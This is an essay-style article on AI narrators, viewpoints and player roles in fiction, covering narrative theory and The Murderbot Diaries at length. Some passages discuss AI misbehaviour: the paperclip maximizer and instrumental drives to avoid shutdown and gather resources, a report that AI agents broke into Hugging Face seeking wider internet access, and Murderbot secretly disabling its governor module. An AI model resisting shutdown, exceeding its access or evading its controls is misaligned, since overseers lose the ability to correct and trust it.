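# AI as narrator, viewpoint and player role in fiction and games

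## What it means to tell a story from the machine's side

Most fiction about artificial intelligence follows the people who build the machine, work beside it or run from it. A smaller body of novels, short stories, scenarios and games instead puts the reader or player in the machine's position. Taking the machine's side in this sense means hearing its voice, following its thoughts or making its choices, and a reader can do that while hoping that all of its plans fail.

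Telling a story from a machine's side is difficult because authors and readers are human and the machine is not. An author who gives the machine a mind much like a person's may end up with a story about a person who only looks like a machine, but without such a mind, the character may be impossible to follow. Whether an author can avoid both problems depends partly on what a story needs in order to be a story and partly on what people are able to imagine.

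### Three ways of taking the machine's side

An AI can be the narrator, the voice that tells the story. A narrator may or may not be a character in the story. Murderbot, the part-organic security robot in Martha Wells's *The Murderbot Diaries*, narrates its adventures as "I".

An outside narrator can also tell the story by following the AI's perceptions and thoughts. The AI is then the viewpoint character, which narrative theorists call the "focalizer". The story of Sable, the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is told this way.

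An AI can be the player role in a game, which means the player makes its decisions. In the browser game *Universal Paperclips*, the player controls an AI that manufactures paperclips.

An author who makes a machine the first-person narrator has to find words for what goes on inside it, and usually has to give it a reason for telling anyone. An outside narrator can describe in ordinary English a process that involves no English, but the reader has to trust the translation. A game designer who casts the player as the machine can leave out its thoughts completely, because the player already has a reason to act, though it may not be the machine's reason.

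### Feelings and reasons

These works separate interiority from legible motive, two things that readers tend to group together as "character". Interiority is the thoughts, feelings and sensations a work attributes to a character. A legible motive is a reason for acting that a reader can understand and use to predict what the character does next.

Suppose that the system running a water-treatment plant receives a shutdown command at two in the morning and keeps running. One author writes it like this:

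> The command came in and something in me went cold. I had dreaded it for weeks, but now that it was here I felt almost calm. I let it go by, and I have never understood why.

Another author writes a log:

> 02:00. Received shutdown command. Filter flush 80 per cent complete. If the pumps stop now, untreated water enters the main. Declined. Flush ends 02:40.

The first passage describes only the system's dread and odd calm, so the reader can't tell what it will do when the next command arrives. The log describes no feelings, but a reader can predict from it that the system will probably obey at 02:40, and that if an engineer cuts the power to the pumps at 02:20, it will probably look for another supply. Most novelists convey both what a character feels and what it is likely to do. A writer who says only "The system did not shut down" hasn't told the reader either of these things.

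A reader may well find the log conscientious, even a little heroic. That is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, with or without good grounds. Here the reader supplies all of those traits, and the log is at least coherent without them. The philosopher Nagel (1974) made a similar separation in *What is it like to be a bat?*, where he wrote that one could ascribe goals and beliefs to robots that behaved like people and yet "experienced nothing". He added in a note that such robots might be impossible, but that nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

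### Whether a story needs a humanlike mind

The strictest answer comes from the literary theorist Monika Fludernik, whose *Towards a 'Natural' Narratology* (1996) makes narrative depend on what she calls experientiality. Roughly, a text has this quality when it evokes what some humanlike consciousness lives through. Her model is conversation in which a person tells others about something that happened to her. Caracciolo (2013), in *Experientiality*, groups what such a teller conveys under four headings: having a body in a particular place, acting towards goals, moving through time, and judging events by how they felt. Fludernik treats the body as primary and thinks the other three can be included under it. In her theory, a narrative can lack a plot but must have a "human (anthropomorphic) experiencer of some sort at some narrative level".

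On this account the dread passage is a narrative and the log is barely one, since Fludernik assigns little or no narrativity to factual reports and summaries. But her wording leaves room for AI fiction. "Anthropomorphic" covers robots that feel as people do, which includes most talking robots in fiction. "At some narrative level" allows the human experience to belong to someone other than the machine, such as a witness or a narrator looking on. The theory therefore makes a testable prediction about stories with machines in them. If an author removes human experience from the AI, the work should stop feeling like a story unless that experience appears elsewhere in it.

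Other theorists have resisted equating narrative with experience. Jan Alber objected that this makes the category too wide, because a lyric poem can portray a consciousness in detail while barely telling a story. Caracciolo compromises by treating experientiality as necessary for narrative but not sufficient. His grounds for calling it necessary are looser than Fludernik's: stories engage human concerns and draw on what their readers have lived through. The log meets that standard if its reader cares about drinking water. Caracciolo also points out that Fludernik never settles whether experientiality is a property of the text or something that happens between text and reader. This ambiguity matters for games because a player can be tense, greedy or bored while the character on the screen has no inner life.

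A rival school studies the narratives that Fludernik's model fits worst. *Unnatural Narrative* (Alber, 2013) defines these as narratives with tellers, characters, times or places that could not exist in the actual world, and its list of impossible narrators includes a tree, a corpse and a baby without a brain. Many such impossibilities stop seeming odd once a genre has grown up around them, as with the talking fox in a fable. Alber puts rebelling robots in the same group, though science fiction explains by technology what older genres explained by magic. A robot narrator can therefore break the rules of real-life storytelling without seeming strange to readers. It may no longer break those rules at all, because Alber's test is whether the thing could exist, and chatbots now produce first-person stories on request. Whether a machine could feel what it narrates remains an open question.

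Critics in this school disagree about what readers should do with an impossible narrator. Alber holds that readers can only interpret one with the mental equipment they have from human life, and he has set out the strategies they use. Brian Richardson, Stefan Iversen, Maria Mäkelä and Henrik Skov Nielsen think this makes the material too familiar, and that readers may leave its strangeness unexplained. Alber sees a danger in their approach too, because a critic who declares these impossibilities beyond comprehension has stopped asking what they have to do with human beings. He considers that question reasonable because human authors invented them.

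*Unnatural and Cognitive Perspectives on Narrative* (Alber, Caracciolo and colleagues, 2018), written by five theorists from the two camps, tests their disagreement on a single sentence by Kafka. In "Wish to Become a Red Indian", a rider throws away spurs and reins that were never there and finally loses sight of the horse's neck and head. On the cognitive reading, readers feel the gallop because words for movement stir up traces of their own bodily past, even if they have never ridden. On the opposing reading, Kafka's use of the impersonal German *man* ("one") rather than "I" means that the text needs no person-like narrator and the wish belongs to nobody. If that is right, an author could write from a machine's side with nobody behind the words. Kafka's piece is only a paragraph long, however, and it is unclear whether anyone could keep this up for three hundred pages.

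Bernaerts, Caracciolo and colleagues (2014), in *The Storied Lives of Non-Human Narrators*, argue that readers of such fiction project human experience onto the creature or object but also have to acknowledge that it is not human, which may unsettle their assumptions about people. O'Key (2020), in *Animal Collectives*, quotes their term for this, a "double dialectic of empathy and defamiliarization", where defamiliarization means making the familiar look strange. For example, a robot narrator might describe a handshake as two people testing each other's grip. The reader recognises the handshake and warms to the robot for noticing this, but also finds handshakes slightly peculiar. The estrangement here depends on some empathy, so the two don't compete.

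There is a little experimental evidence on how the two balance out. *Empathy for the inanimate* had 200 participants judge stories whose characters were either animate or inanimate, and were mainly either agents, who do things, or experiencers, who perceive and feel. Participants found the stories with inanimate characters less emotionally engaging. Making a character inanimate also estranged readers more when the character was an agent than when it was an experiencer. If this carries over to AI, the log should be more alien than the dread passage, and an author who wants a strange machine should write less about its feelings. It may not carry over, because readers have spent decades with talking computers in films and may attribute a mind to one much more readily than to an ordinary inanimate object.

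O'Key raises a different doubt, about the novel itself. Fiction has many animals that say "I" but few that say "we". O'Key found a handful of poems and one short story, Karen Joy Fowler's "Us" (2013), in which laboratory rats speak together, but knew of no long work in the voice of an animal collective. He argues that the novel developed around the individual person and pushes any narrator towards being one. Even Fowler's rats complain that breeding has taken away their individual personality. An AI that runs as thousands of copies would meet the same pressure. An entry on narrative on the website Critical Posthumanism distinguishes this historical tie between the Western novel and humanism from the more general tendency of all stories to centre on human experience. It holds that stories can overcome both if tellers and audiences make the effort.

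### What people can imagine

Nagel's bat example shows how far that work can go. Bats find their way by sonar, which resembles nothing in human perception. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel argued that this only reveals what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. People can ascribe only general kinds of experience to the animal, such as pain, hunger or a sense of objects in the space ahead.

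Thomas Nagel was less absolute than his reputation suggests about whether humans can imagine being a bat. In a note to "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", he observed that some blind people detect objects by clicking or tapping, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He added that understanding comes in degrees and is partial even between two people. On that view, a story told from a bat's point of view would be sketchy but still worth something.

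An AI's experience is harder to write about than a bat's. In the preface to a reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) recalled that his example depended on confidence that the bat's experience is real, whatever it is like. He chose bats because they are mammals, and hardly anyone doubts that mammals feel. Nobody has that confidence about a computer, so a writer who describes an AI's feelings must guess both whether it has any and what they are.

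Nagel's 1974 essay ends with a suggestion for philosophers that novelists could also use. He proposed looking for concepts that would describe the structure of an experience to beings who cannot have it, as one might try to explain sight to a person blind from birth. The description would always leave something out, but it might convey the structure of the experience even if it could not convey the feel. An author can do this with a machine by describing what it can distinguish, how fast, and what it cannot detect, without making any claim about how this feels.

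Yudkowsky's complaint is about prediction as much as feeling. He made it in a 2008 essay, which the site Read the Sequences carries as *Humans in Funny Suits*. Science-fiction fans use that phrase for aliens who are human except for their make-up. Yudkowsky argues that appearance doesn't matter, and that even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker of around the year 2000. He extends the charge to AIs on screen, betting that the next one will get angry and show it on its face just as a human would.

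Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. The only minds our ancestors had to model in detail were like their own, and the easiest way to do that is to let your own brain imitate the other mind, borrow its anger and beliefs, and see what you would do. He calls this "empathic inference". It works tolerably on other people but gives the wrong answer for a mind with different emotions or none, and the person using it may never notice. Yudkowsky concedes that he could write about aliens with unfamiliar emotions, but that neither he nor his readers would feel those emotions, however skilled the writing. But he also criticizes the easy alternative, an incomprehensible alien who does whatever the plot requires.

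That leaves writers little room. The character needs a legible motive, one that explains its behaviour and that readers can work out, but no humanlike interiority for them to empathize with. Yudkowsky's own example of a truly alien process is natural selection, which builds complicated machines and has no emotions, and which biologists took decades to stop treating as a kind of person. For success in fiction, he praises Jack Vance's human cultures and Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye*. These are awkward models for anyone writing an AI, because Vance wrote about humans, Niven and Pournelle wrote about aliens, and natural selection is not a character.

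### Motives without fellow feeling

The usual candidate for an AI of this kind is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky mentioned it on a mailing list in March 2003, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in a paper the same year. According to GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry from the LessWrong forum, paperclips were chosen because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The AI makes itself more intelligent because that helps it make more paperclips. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into factories, and it will not revise its goal, since a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. It has no malice toward people, but they die because it uses up what they need to live. Many readers took this as a story about someone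 carelessly ordering an AI to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. The entry's newer name, "squiggle maximizer", suits that version better. The two readings make quite different stories, because only in the first does the AI's motive come from what a person intended.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means to something else. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is to make paperclips, while steel, electricity, intelligence and its own survival are instrumental goals. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to share a few instrumental ones, because staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the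 example of a machine sent for coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on that nobody programmed into it. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, said they similarly worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, without a more specific plan for it.

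Instrumental goals make an alien AI character much easier for readers to follow. A reader who could never want a universe of paperclips can still understand a character who wants money, allies and freedom from interference, because people want those things too, for much the same reasons. The strangeness lies in the character's final goal. But instrumental goals also give writers an excuse to produce an ordinary human schemer, afraid of death and fond of power, and defend it by saying that any AI would protect itself and seek resources. A paperclip maximizer does avoid shutdown, but it needs no fear to do so, and a writer who adds the fear has made the character human again.

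### Early machine narrators

Authors were writing in a machine's voice well before any of this theory. Eando Binder, a joint pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, published "I, Robot" in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939, eleven years before Isaac Asimov's collection of the same title. The story is the robot Adam Link's own written account, composed after people blame him for the death of the scientist who built him. Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* appeared in Polish in stages, the first part within *Imaginary Magnitude* in 1973 and the full book in 1981. Its supercomputer lectures to human listeners as "I", but fictional human scholars write the surrounding pages, and one of them warns that Golem has neither personality nor character, though it can put on any personality it likes. John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983) returns to the memoir, with a household robot recounting his own career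 of murder. Adam Link's hurt and Tik-Tok's spite are human feelings that readers understand without help. Lem tried to portray a mind without such feelings and surrounded it with human commentators, which is roughly what one would expect from Fludernik's theory.

Such narrators have become more common since. The book-length study *A tale told by a machine* (2023) covers *Ancillary Justice*, *Aurora*, *All Systems Red* and *Klara and the Sun*, among others. According to its publisher's summary, these novels suggest that selfhood is an illusion, and they also argue for extending humanist principles to machines because machines are not so different from people. A novelist who wants readers to grant machines rights for that reason has a strong incentive to write humanlike machines.

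### Four questions for each work

The same four questions apply to a novel, a scenario and a game, and the answers need not line up.

1. Who tells the story, or who acts? An AI that says "I", an outside narrator and a player each know different things about the machine, and a human editor or witness may be supplying the experience that the machine lacks.
2. What does the machine perceive? This is where an author can be strange at no cost to clarity, by describing what the machine can and cannot detect.
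3. What does the author have it feel? The answer may be a great deal or nothing, and sometimes the work leaves it to the reader, who will usually put something there.
4. Where do its motives come from? They may come from an instruction, from training that went somewhere nobody intended, from the person holding the mouse, or from human nature, which the author has lent to the machine without saying so.

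## The Murderbot Diaries

Martha Wells had written mostly fantasy before she published *All Systems Red*, the first of *The Murderbot Diaries*, in 2017. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novella, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wells, Martha*. Seven more books have followed, up to *Platform Decay* in May 2026. The first-person narrator is a security robot that is sarcastic, easily embarrassed and fond of soap operas, and its thoughts are easy to follow. Wells deliberately gave it a humanlike mind, and the series is a good test of what an author can do with such a narrator.

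"Murderbot" is the narrator's private name for itself. Officially it is a SecUnit, or security unit, which a company rents out to guard people on dangerous planets. *Rebel Cyborgs* (Menendez, 2022) describes its mind as mainly artificial intelligence with some human brain tissue. Under the armour it has a human face. Much of the action takes place in the Corporation Rim, a region of space where companies run nearly everything and treat SecUnits as equipment. A device in its head called the governor module monitors its behaviour and punishes disobedience by burning out bits of the brain tissue or by killing it.

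When the first book opens, Murderbot has already disabled its governor module and told nobody. "I could have become a mass murderer after I hacked my governor module," it begins, before explaining that it found the entertainment channels instead. It keeps doing its job, because the company would destroy a SecUnit it knew was free. According to KBIA's *'Murderbot' Is Not Your Typical AI*, it has got through about 35,000 hours of films, plays, books and music in a little over 35,000 hours of secret freedom, which a person could manage only by giving up work and sleep.

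In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot's clients are a survey team from Preservation, an independent society outside the Rim, and Murderbot saves them from a rival company that is trying to kill them. Their leader, Dr Mensah, buys Murderbot from its owner to keep it safe, but it soon leaves on its own. In later books it investigates a massacre in its past, gathers evidence against the company that attacked the team, and rescues Mensah. In *Platform Decay* it sneaks onto a Rim station with the help of Three, another SecUnit. Publishers Weekly's *Platform Decay* calls this an extraction mission. Wells has one more book under contract, and Books of Brilliance's *Murderbot Diaries May Be Ending Soon* (2026) quotes her as saying that it "may be the last book".

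### How the voice works

*Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), the sixth book, opens with Murderbot, now on Preservation's space station, examining a corpse. It scans the body, compares the readings with stored data on how bodies cool and how blood settles, and gives the time since death as "Four hours, approximately." Indah, a senior security officer who dislikes having it around, asks how it knows. Murderbot converts the scan and the comparison into "a report that humans could read" and sends it to her. Before she has finished objecting, a technician comes in and gives the same estimate.

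Wells never shows the reader the report, only Murderbot's running commentary on the scene. Murderbot says that it has seen a lot of dead humans ("I mean, a lot"), that the fluids are disgusting, and that Indah always looks annoyed in its company. When she finally finishes reading, it remarks that humans take forever. The report would probably look like the water plant's log, accurate but hardly a story in Fludernik's sense. Murderbot's asides supply the experience that Fludernik thinks a narrative needs.

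Murderbot even turns numbers into asides. The station's threat assessment for murder stands at 7 per cent, and Murderbot adds that only an uninhabited planet would score lower. Wells uses the figure, which looks like the output of a risk model, to show what Murderbot thinks of people. She does something similar later in the book, when Murderbot lists its own components, starting with cloned human tissue and augments (built-in technology) and ending with "anxiety, depression, and unfocused rage". By *Platform Decay* it has installed a subroutine to check its emotions, after some trouble with false memories. Subterranean Press' *Announcing PLATFORM DECAY by Martha Wells* includes a sample reading: "Emotion check: Oh, for f—".

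A mind that watches several camera feeds at once is awkward to write, since sentences come one at a time. Wells handles this with brackets. While Murderbot deals with Indah, she mentions in brackets that it is still scanning the scene and that a group of drones is circling overhead, sending it video. Murderbot's complaints go in brackets too, so a second camera feed reads much like another passing thought. This makes the narration very easy to follow. It also makes Murderbot seem less strange, because the reader learns that it is watching many feeds without having to follow them all.

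The chapter's first scene ends with Murderbot grumbling that Preservation makes everything complicated. It denies that this is a metaphor for its own experience there, then admits, "Okay, yes, it is a metaphor."

David Dark quotes the other passage, from *All Systems Red*, in Paste's *Let My Machine Talk to Me*. Gurathin, a member of the survey team, has an implant that gives him access to Murderbot's internal feed, and he tells his colleagues what it calls itself. "I opened my eyes and looked at him; I couldn't stop myself," Murderbot says. It can tell from the others' expressions that everything it feels is showing in its face, "and I hate that", but it says only "That was private" aloud.

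Murderbot doesn't name its feelings in these lines. It reports a lapse in self-control and then what it sees in other people's faces, and the reader infers that it is ashamed, furious, or both. There may have been no feelings to record in the water plant log, but Murderbot obviously has them and would rather not discuss them. Elsewhere it does use the word "emotions" when complaining about them: "I hate having emotions about reality; I'd much rather have them about Sanctuary Moon." *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon* is its favourite serial.

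### Sorting the machine from the human

If Wells had made the narrator a human bodyguard with a good earpiece and a grudge against his employer, the character could still resent his clients, hide in his room watching soap operas and risk his life for people he claims to dislike. He would still be embarrassed, anxious and reluctantly loyal, and most of the jokes would still work.

He would lose the drones, the scans and the ability to send a written report in the middle of a conversation. He also couldn't free a colleague by sending a file, as Murderbot does more than once. In *Artificial Condition* (2018), Murderbot gives the code that disables a governor module to a ComfortUnit, a construct that its owner uses for sex, although the ComfortUnit has tried to stop or kill Murderbot several times. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot offers the same code to a military construct that is trying to kill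 it.

Broadly, the machine traits help Murderbot solve its problems and the human traits determine which problems it cares about. The governor module is harder to place in either group. No human guard has a device that can detect disobedience and punish it instantly, and Murderbot's years under the module help explain why freedom frightens it. When the military construct hesitates over the offer, Murderbot sympathises, since any change is terrifying to someone who has taken orders every second of its existence. But it finds "having a thing in your head that kills you if you make a mistake" more terrifying. Readers can relate this to human experience, as Paste's reviewer did in thinking of parents, bosses, bullies and God.

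Murderbot's memory is another mixed case. It knows that it once killed clients it was supposed to protect, but the company wiped the records, and only fragments remain in the organic part of its brain. In *Artificial Condition* it returns to the mine where this happened to find out whether its module failed or whether it hacked the module in order to kill. It learns that a rival company had sent malware to sabotage the mine, and several constructs and bots malfunctioned. A human suspect might also have forgotten a killing and dread learning the truth, but wouldn't normally have to ask whether somebody else's software had caused it.

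The question about motives, one of the four to ask of any such work, is thus part of Murderbot's own story, because Murderbot wants to know whether violence is in its design. But its motives are very clear to the reader. It wants to have privacy, watch its shows and keep its clients alive. After fifty pages, a reader can predict that it will complain about a rescue and then carry it out.

### What the neural tissue explains

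Wells said that Murderbot is subject to anxiety and depression, as humans are, because it relies on human neural tissue. She gave this explanation in Scientific American's *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, an interview from after the television series was renewed in July 2025. According to Menendez, *Artificial Condition* suggests that the manufacturer used the tissue because it made the constructs' thinking more flexible and cost less.

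Wells has quite a good defence against the charge of anthropomorphism. She stipulates that part of Murderbot's brain is human, and human brains get frightened, so readers don't have to believe that a processor can produce fear. The human tissue also matters to the plot, because without it the company's wipe would have removed all memory of the massacre.

A character called ART complicates the idea that an AI needs human neurons to have emotions. ART is the artificial intelligence of a research spaceship, far more powerful than Murderbot and with no human tissue. Murderbot's name for it stands for "Asshole Research Transport". Wells told Scientific American that ART doesn't share Murderbot's anxieties, but ART wants company when it watches serials, becomes distressed when the violence is too realistic, and asks Murderbot to pause the episode so that it can grieve for a dead character. One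 could argue that ART is learning these responses from Murderbot, since it records Murderbot's reactions as data to help it process the shows, but it still grieves without neurons.

Wells also said that Murderbot and ART differ because ART's makers intended it to work with people as part of a team, so it has never had to deal with much of what Murderbot has been through. This explanation is about upbringing, so it would work just as well if Murderbot were entirely silicon, as long as it could suffer and its owner made it suffer.

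The tissue also can't explain the way Murderbot talks. Cloned brain cells might give it a capacity for fear, but probably not a habit of making deadpan asides. Within the story, the serials are a more likely source. Wells told KBIA that Murderbot draws on adventure shows to plan a rescue, and it could have picked up its manner from them too. In reality, the voice comes from Wells, who says she put a lot of herself into the first book.

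### Persons, humans and chatbots

Murderbot doesn't want to be human or to get rid of humans, which are both common goals for fictional robots. Wells told KBIA that she was aiming for "what an AI would actually want to do", as opposed to what people assume it wants. In Film Independent's *Bifurcating Character with Incisive and Witty Inner Monologue* (2025), Paul Weitz, who created the television version with his brother Chris, called Murderbot "a third variation", different from Pinocchio, who wants to be human, and the Terminator, who wants to kill everybody.

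At the end of *All Systems Red*, Mensah offers Murderbot a home on Preservation, where it could study anything it likes. Preservation treats bots as citizens, but each must have a human guardian, and Murderbot remarks that "guardian is a nicer word than owner". It also foresees that it would have to talk to humans as though it were one of them, so it leaves. Later, when it needs a public name on Preservation Station, it considers a human alias and a string of numbers that would make people think of it as a robot, and picks "SecUnit", which is what it is. Wells treats being a person as separate from being human, and Murderbot claims only to be a person.

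Wells's remark about what an AI would want is harder to accept. Murderbot watches television because it keeps it sane. Wells told the same interviewer that she has had depression and anxiety all her life and escapes from them the same way, which made Murderbot's habit very easy to imagine. She asked what she would do in the robot's position, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls empathic inference. This produces a convincing character but weak evidence about artificial intelligence, even though Murderbot doesn't want to be human, because a human can have that wish too.

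When an interviewer for Scientific American asked Wells whether ChatGPT should count as a person, she replied that Murderbot is a machine intelligence and ChatGPT is not. She considered "artificial intelligence" a marketing term for powerful algorithms that match patterns in words. She thought nobody had yet built a machine with a "sentient individual intelligence" and that one was probably many years away.

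Her answer contains two independent arguments. The first is that machine intelligence requires an individual who can feel. By that definition, a program could become very good at mathematics or conversation and still not qualify as a machine intelligence, so its achievements wouldn't refute her. The second is that language models sometimes sound vaguely like someone talking and sometimes produce bizarre combinations of words. This argument depends on how well the models performed, so it weakens as they improve.

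Wells also suspects that fiction has helped the industry. She said that years of likeable machines in books and films may have persuaded people that such machines are possible and already here. Companies then take advantage of the human habit of seeing minds in laptops and phones. Wells didn't say so, but *The Murderbot Diaries* must be among the books that have this effect on readers, because the series encourages them to love a machine.

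### Autistic readers

*I Don't Want to Be Human* (Anderson, 2024) examines how neurodivergent readers, particularly autistic readers, came to see Murderbot as one of their own. Wells, the series' author, at first resisted their diagnosis but has more recently acknowledged that she is neurodivergent herself.

Wells told Scientific American that she knew about her anxiety but did not know she "probably had autism" until she had written the books and readers began asking how she portrayed neurodiversity so well. She had thought she was describing how everyone's mind works. She now believes that the detail drew readers in, because she thinks people identify with specific feelings. Genre writers often assume the opposite, that more people can identify with a generic character.

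Evidence in the text includes Murderbot's dislike of eye contact, its preference for being alone, and its detailed knowledge of its favourite shows. It tells readers that a murderbot gazing past someone's head is probably not planning to kill anyone, and is more likely "frantically trying to come up with a reply". Anderson also compares the governor module to masking, the effort that many autistic people make to hide their traits and pass as neurotypical. The comparison fits best after the hack, when Murderbot no longer has to obey but must pretend that it does, and a slip could get it killed.

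People mask under social pressure, while the module is a machine that burns its victim's brain. Other readers have also seen themselves in the pretence. Petra Mayer of NPR Books told KBIA that Murderbot speaks to anyone who has had to "put on a face" to get by. The autistic reading is more exact because it explains details, such as the gaze to the left of someone's head, that mean little in a general story about hiding.

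Murderbot's avoidance of eye contact also makes it harder to separate machine traits from human ones. Wells took the trait from human life, and nothing about robots requires it, but a neurotypical reader might attribute it to Murderbot's being a robot. An autistic reader may find Murderbot's reasons easier to follow than those of the humans around it, so how easily its mind can be followed depends a good deal on the reader.

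### A human outsider in armour

Yudkowsky's phrase "humans in funny suits" fits Murderbot almost literally, since it wears armour over a human face. Admirers of the series also describe Murderbot as human, but as a compliment. Mayer called it "a lot more human than a lot of humans I know". Brett (2026), in *Review of Murderbot*, finds it "as human as the beings it is forced to serve" and attributes both its pain and its humour to that. Some reviewers don't keep to the pronoun "it". The *Library Journal* notice on the publisher's page praises Murderbot for growing "without any desire to be human" but refers to it as "they".

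On this view, Wells has written about an anxious, mistreated person who sees through drones instead of eyes. Readers find nothing in Murderbot that they couldn't find in a shy human with a dangerous job. If the purpose of a machine narrator is to discover a different kind of mind, Wells hardly attempts it.

Menendez reads the books as a story about labour. In Wells's future, companies still treat workers as they always have, and constructs have joined those they don't count as people. Most films about rogue machines instead show technology advancing until machines replace or enslave us. Chris Weitz called the first season "basically a slavery narrative" and said it mattered to Wells that Murderbot had been sentient from the start. Humans in the Rim also sign themselves into indentured labour. Wells connects this with the present, where she thinks the law has come close to making a corporation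 more of a person than a human being is.

A humanlike narrator is essential to that kind of story. The company says that Murderbot is equipment, but the reader knows from the first page that the company is wrong, because Murderbot is already complaining. If Wells had left it unclear whether Murderbot could feel, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had wronged it, and the book would become a puzzle about consciousness. She settles that question at the start so that she can ask what people owe to a mind they have manufactured and what they would do to avoid meeting that obligation.

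This also gives Murderbot a reason to tell its story, which machine narrators often lack. Križková (2024), in *The Diary of the Artifically Inteligent Android*, points out that the "diaries" have no dated entries and are closer to a memoir. She argues that hacking the module is Murderbot's rebellion, and that telling the story could spread it. The novels support her argument. The Rim's serials always portray SecUnits as villains or villains' minions, and Murderbot half believes this. Mensah later suggests a documentary about SecUnits in Murderbot's own words. In *Network Effect*, the fifth book, Murderbot sends a captive SecUnit a file of its memories and explains, "I want you to know who I am and what I can do". Murderbot includes the code to disable the governor module before the other unit has agreed to help, and the memories persuade that unit to free itself.

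The defence works against critics who fault the series as a failed forecast. It works less well for Wells's own remark about what an AI would actually want, which does sound like a claim about real machines. Another drawback is that readers side with Murderbot because its feelings resemble theirs, so the books offer little help in thinking about a machine whose feelings are unrecognisable, or one that might have none. Murderbot itself would probably object to being liked for that resemblance, since it turned down Mensah's offer of a home to avoid having to earn its place by acting human.

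The makers of the television series disagree about how far to trust the comparison. Chris Weitz reasoned in the Film Independent interview that language models learn from what humans have written, that people are basically good, and that such systems act as they think humans would. Alexander Skarsgård, who plays Murderbot, was more cautious in a radio interview that Tamagawa (2025) produced. He said AI inspires and frightens him, and he said of a freed android that contentedly watches soap operas, "I don't think we should really bet on that outcome." He has good grounds for caution, because Wells wrote Murderbot to be harmless to most people and her plot depends on it.

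### Two performances on screen

Apple TV+ released a ten-episode adaptation of *All Systems Red* in 2025. A first-person book is in effect all voice-over, as Chris Weitz observed, but a film-maker who does the same on screen will end up explaining everything twice. The Weitz brothers kept a good deal of voice-over and tried to use it for contrast. Skarsgård's face gives away almost nothing, while in voice-over he tells the audience how stupid everybody is. Paul Weitz described this as two performances at once, and said they realised during filming how expressive the voice could be because Skarsgård was doing so little with his face.

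The voiceover took months to get right. Skarsgård recorded extra lines in Stockholm, New York and Los Angeles, sometimes trying a line 100 or 200 ways, and each had to fit the time before another actor spoke. The most common complaint about the show is its short episodes, which run 22 to 25 minutes. Chris Weitz partly blames the voiceover, which filled so many pages of script that the makers had worried about episodes running long.

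Murderbot can also keep less to itself on television. In the novel, readers learn that its face has shown what it feels only because it tells them so, with some disgust. Television viewers can watch the face directly, and Brett praises the tiny movements of Skarsgård's eyes and features that reveal what Murderbot is trying to hide. The helmet offers some cover, but the film-makers controlled that too. Hogg (2025) notes in *Following the Data Stream of a Sentient Android for Murderbot* that visual-effects artists sometimes opened or closed it digitally to make an edit work.

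Voice-over can also change the meaning of an action. When a hostile SecUnit forces a module into Murderbot that will make it kill its clients, Murderbot tries to kill itself first. Without the voice-over, this would look like noble sacrifice. The Weitzes wanted something less sentimental, so Murderbot swears at the idea in the voice-over. Chris Weitz says it acts out of spite, because it refuses to let anyone use it and then blame a rogue robot. They also made Murderbot's affection for the team harder to detect. Skarsgård wanted to delay any sign of it, and Paul Weitz thinks the delay added tension to the whole series.

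In one scene, after a giant centipede attacks two members of the team, Murderbot opens its helmet and calms one of them with a few reassuring lines from an episode of its favourite serial. Later, as it repairs itself and relives its own bad memories, it recites the same lines to itself. Brett takes this as evidence of empathy. The scene also shows that Murderbot has learned how to comfort people from scripts, and that the scripts comfort Murderbot too.

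Reviews were warm. The A.V. Club's *Murderbot season two recruits basically every actor alive* calls the show a "genial and genially strange adaptation". Brett writes in his review that it succeeds "remarkably, hilariously, and poignantly", though he discloses that he is Wells's friend and the archivist of her papers. GamesRadar+'s *Hit sci-fi show starring The Northman's Alexander Skarsgård gets renewed* reported positive reviews and a 96 per cent score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Scientific American gives the same figure as an audience rating, so it may measure viewers' enthusiasm more than critics'. The praise is mostly for the show's comedy and tenderness. *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2* singles out the inner monologue and how precisely Murderbot's discomfort matches that of autistic and neurodivergent viewers.

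Apple (2025) announced a second season on 10 July 2025, the day before the first one ended. *Michael Sheen and Severance star join Murderbot season 2* (Craig, 2026) reports that more than 20 new cast members joined in August 2026, including Michael Sheen and Steve Buscemi. Apple has not given a release date. According to Tutto.tv's *Murderbot 2, Steve Buscemi* (2026), Buscemi has finished filming and doubts that the episodes will appear before summer 2027, but this is only his impression. Paul Weitz has said that the season will draw on the second, third and fourth books. The second book introduces ART, a spaceship with no face, so the show cannot contrast a blank expression with what ART's voice says.

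## Ancillary Justice, Aurora, and Klara and the Sun

Murderbot can watch through many drones, but it has one body and talks like a witty person from its first sentence. Three other novels depart further from a human narrator. The narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) once had thousands of bodies. A ship's computer narrates most of Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015) and has to learn what a story is. The robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) notices almost everything and misunderstands a good deal of it. Each narrator keeps something human that readers depend on to follow the rest.

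### One "I" in many bodies

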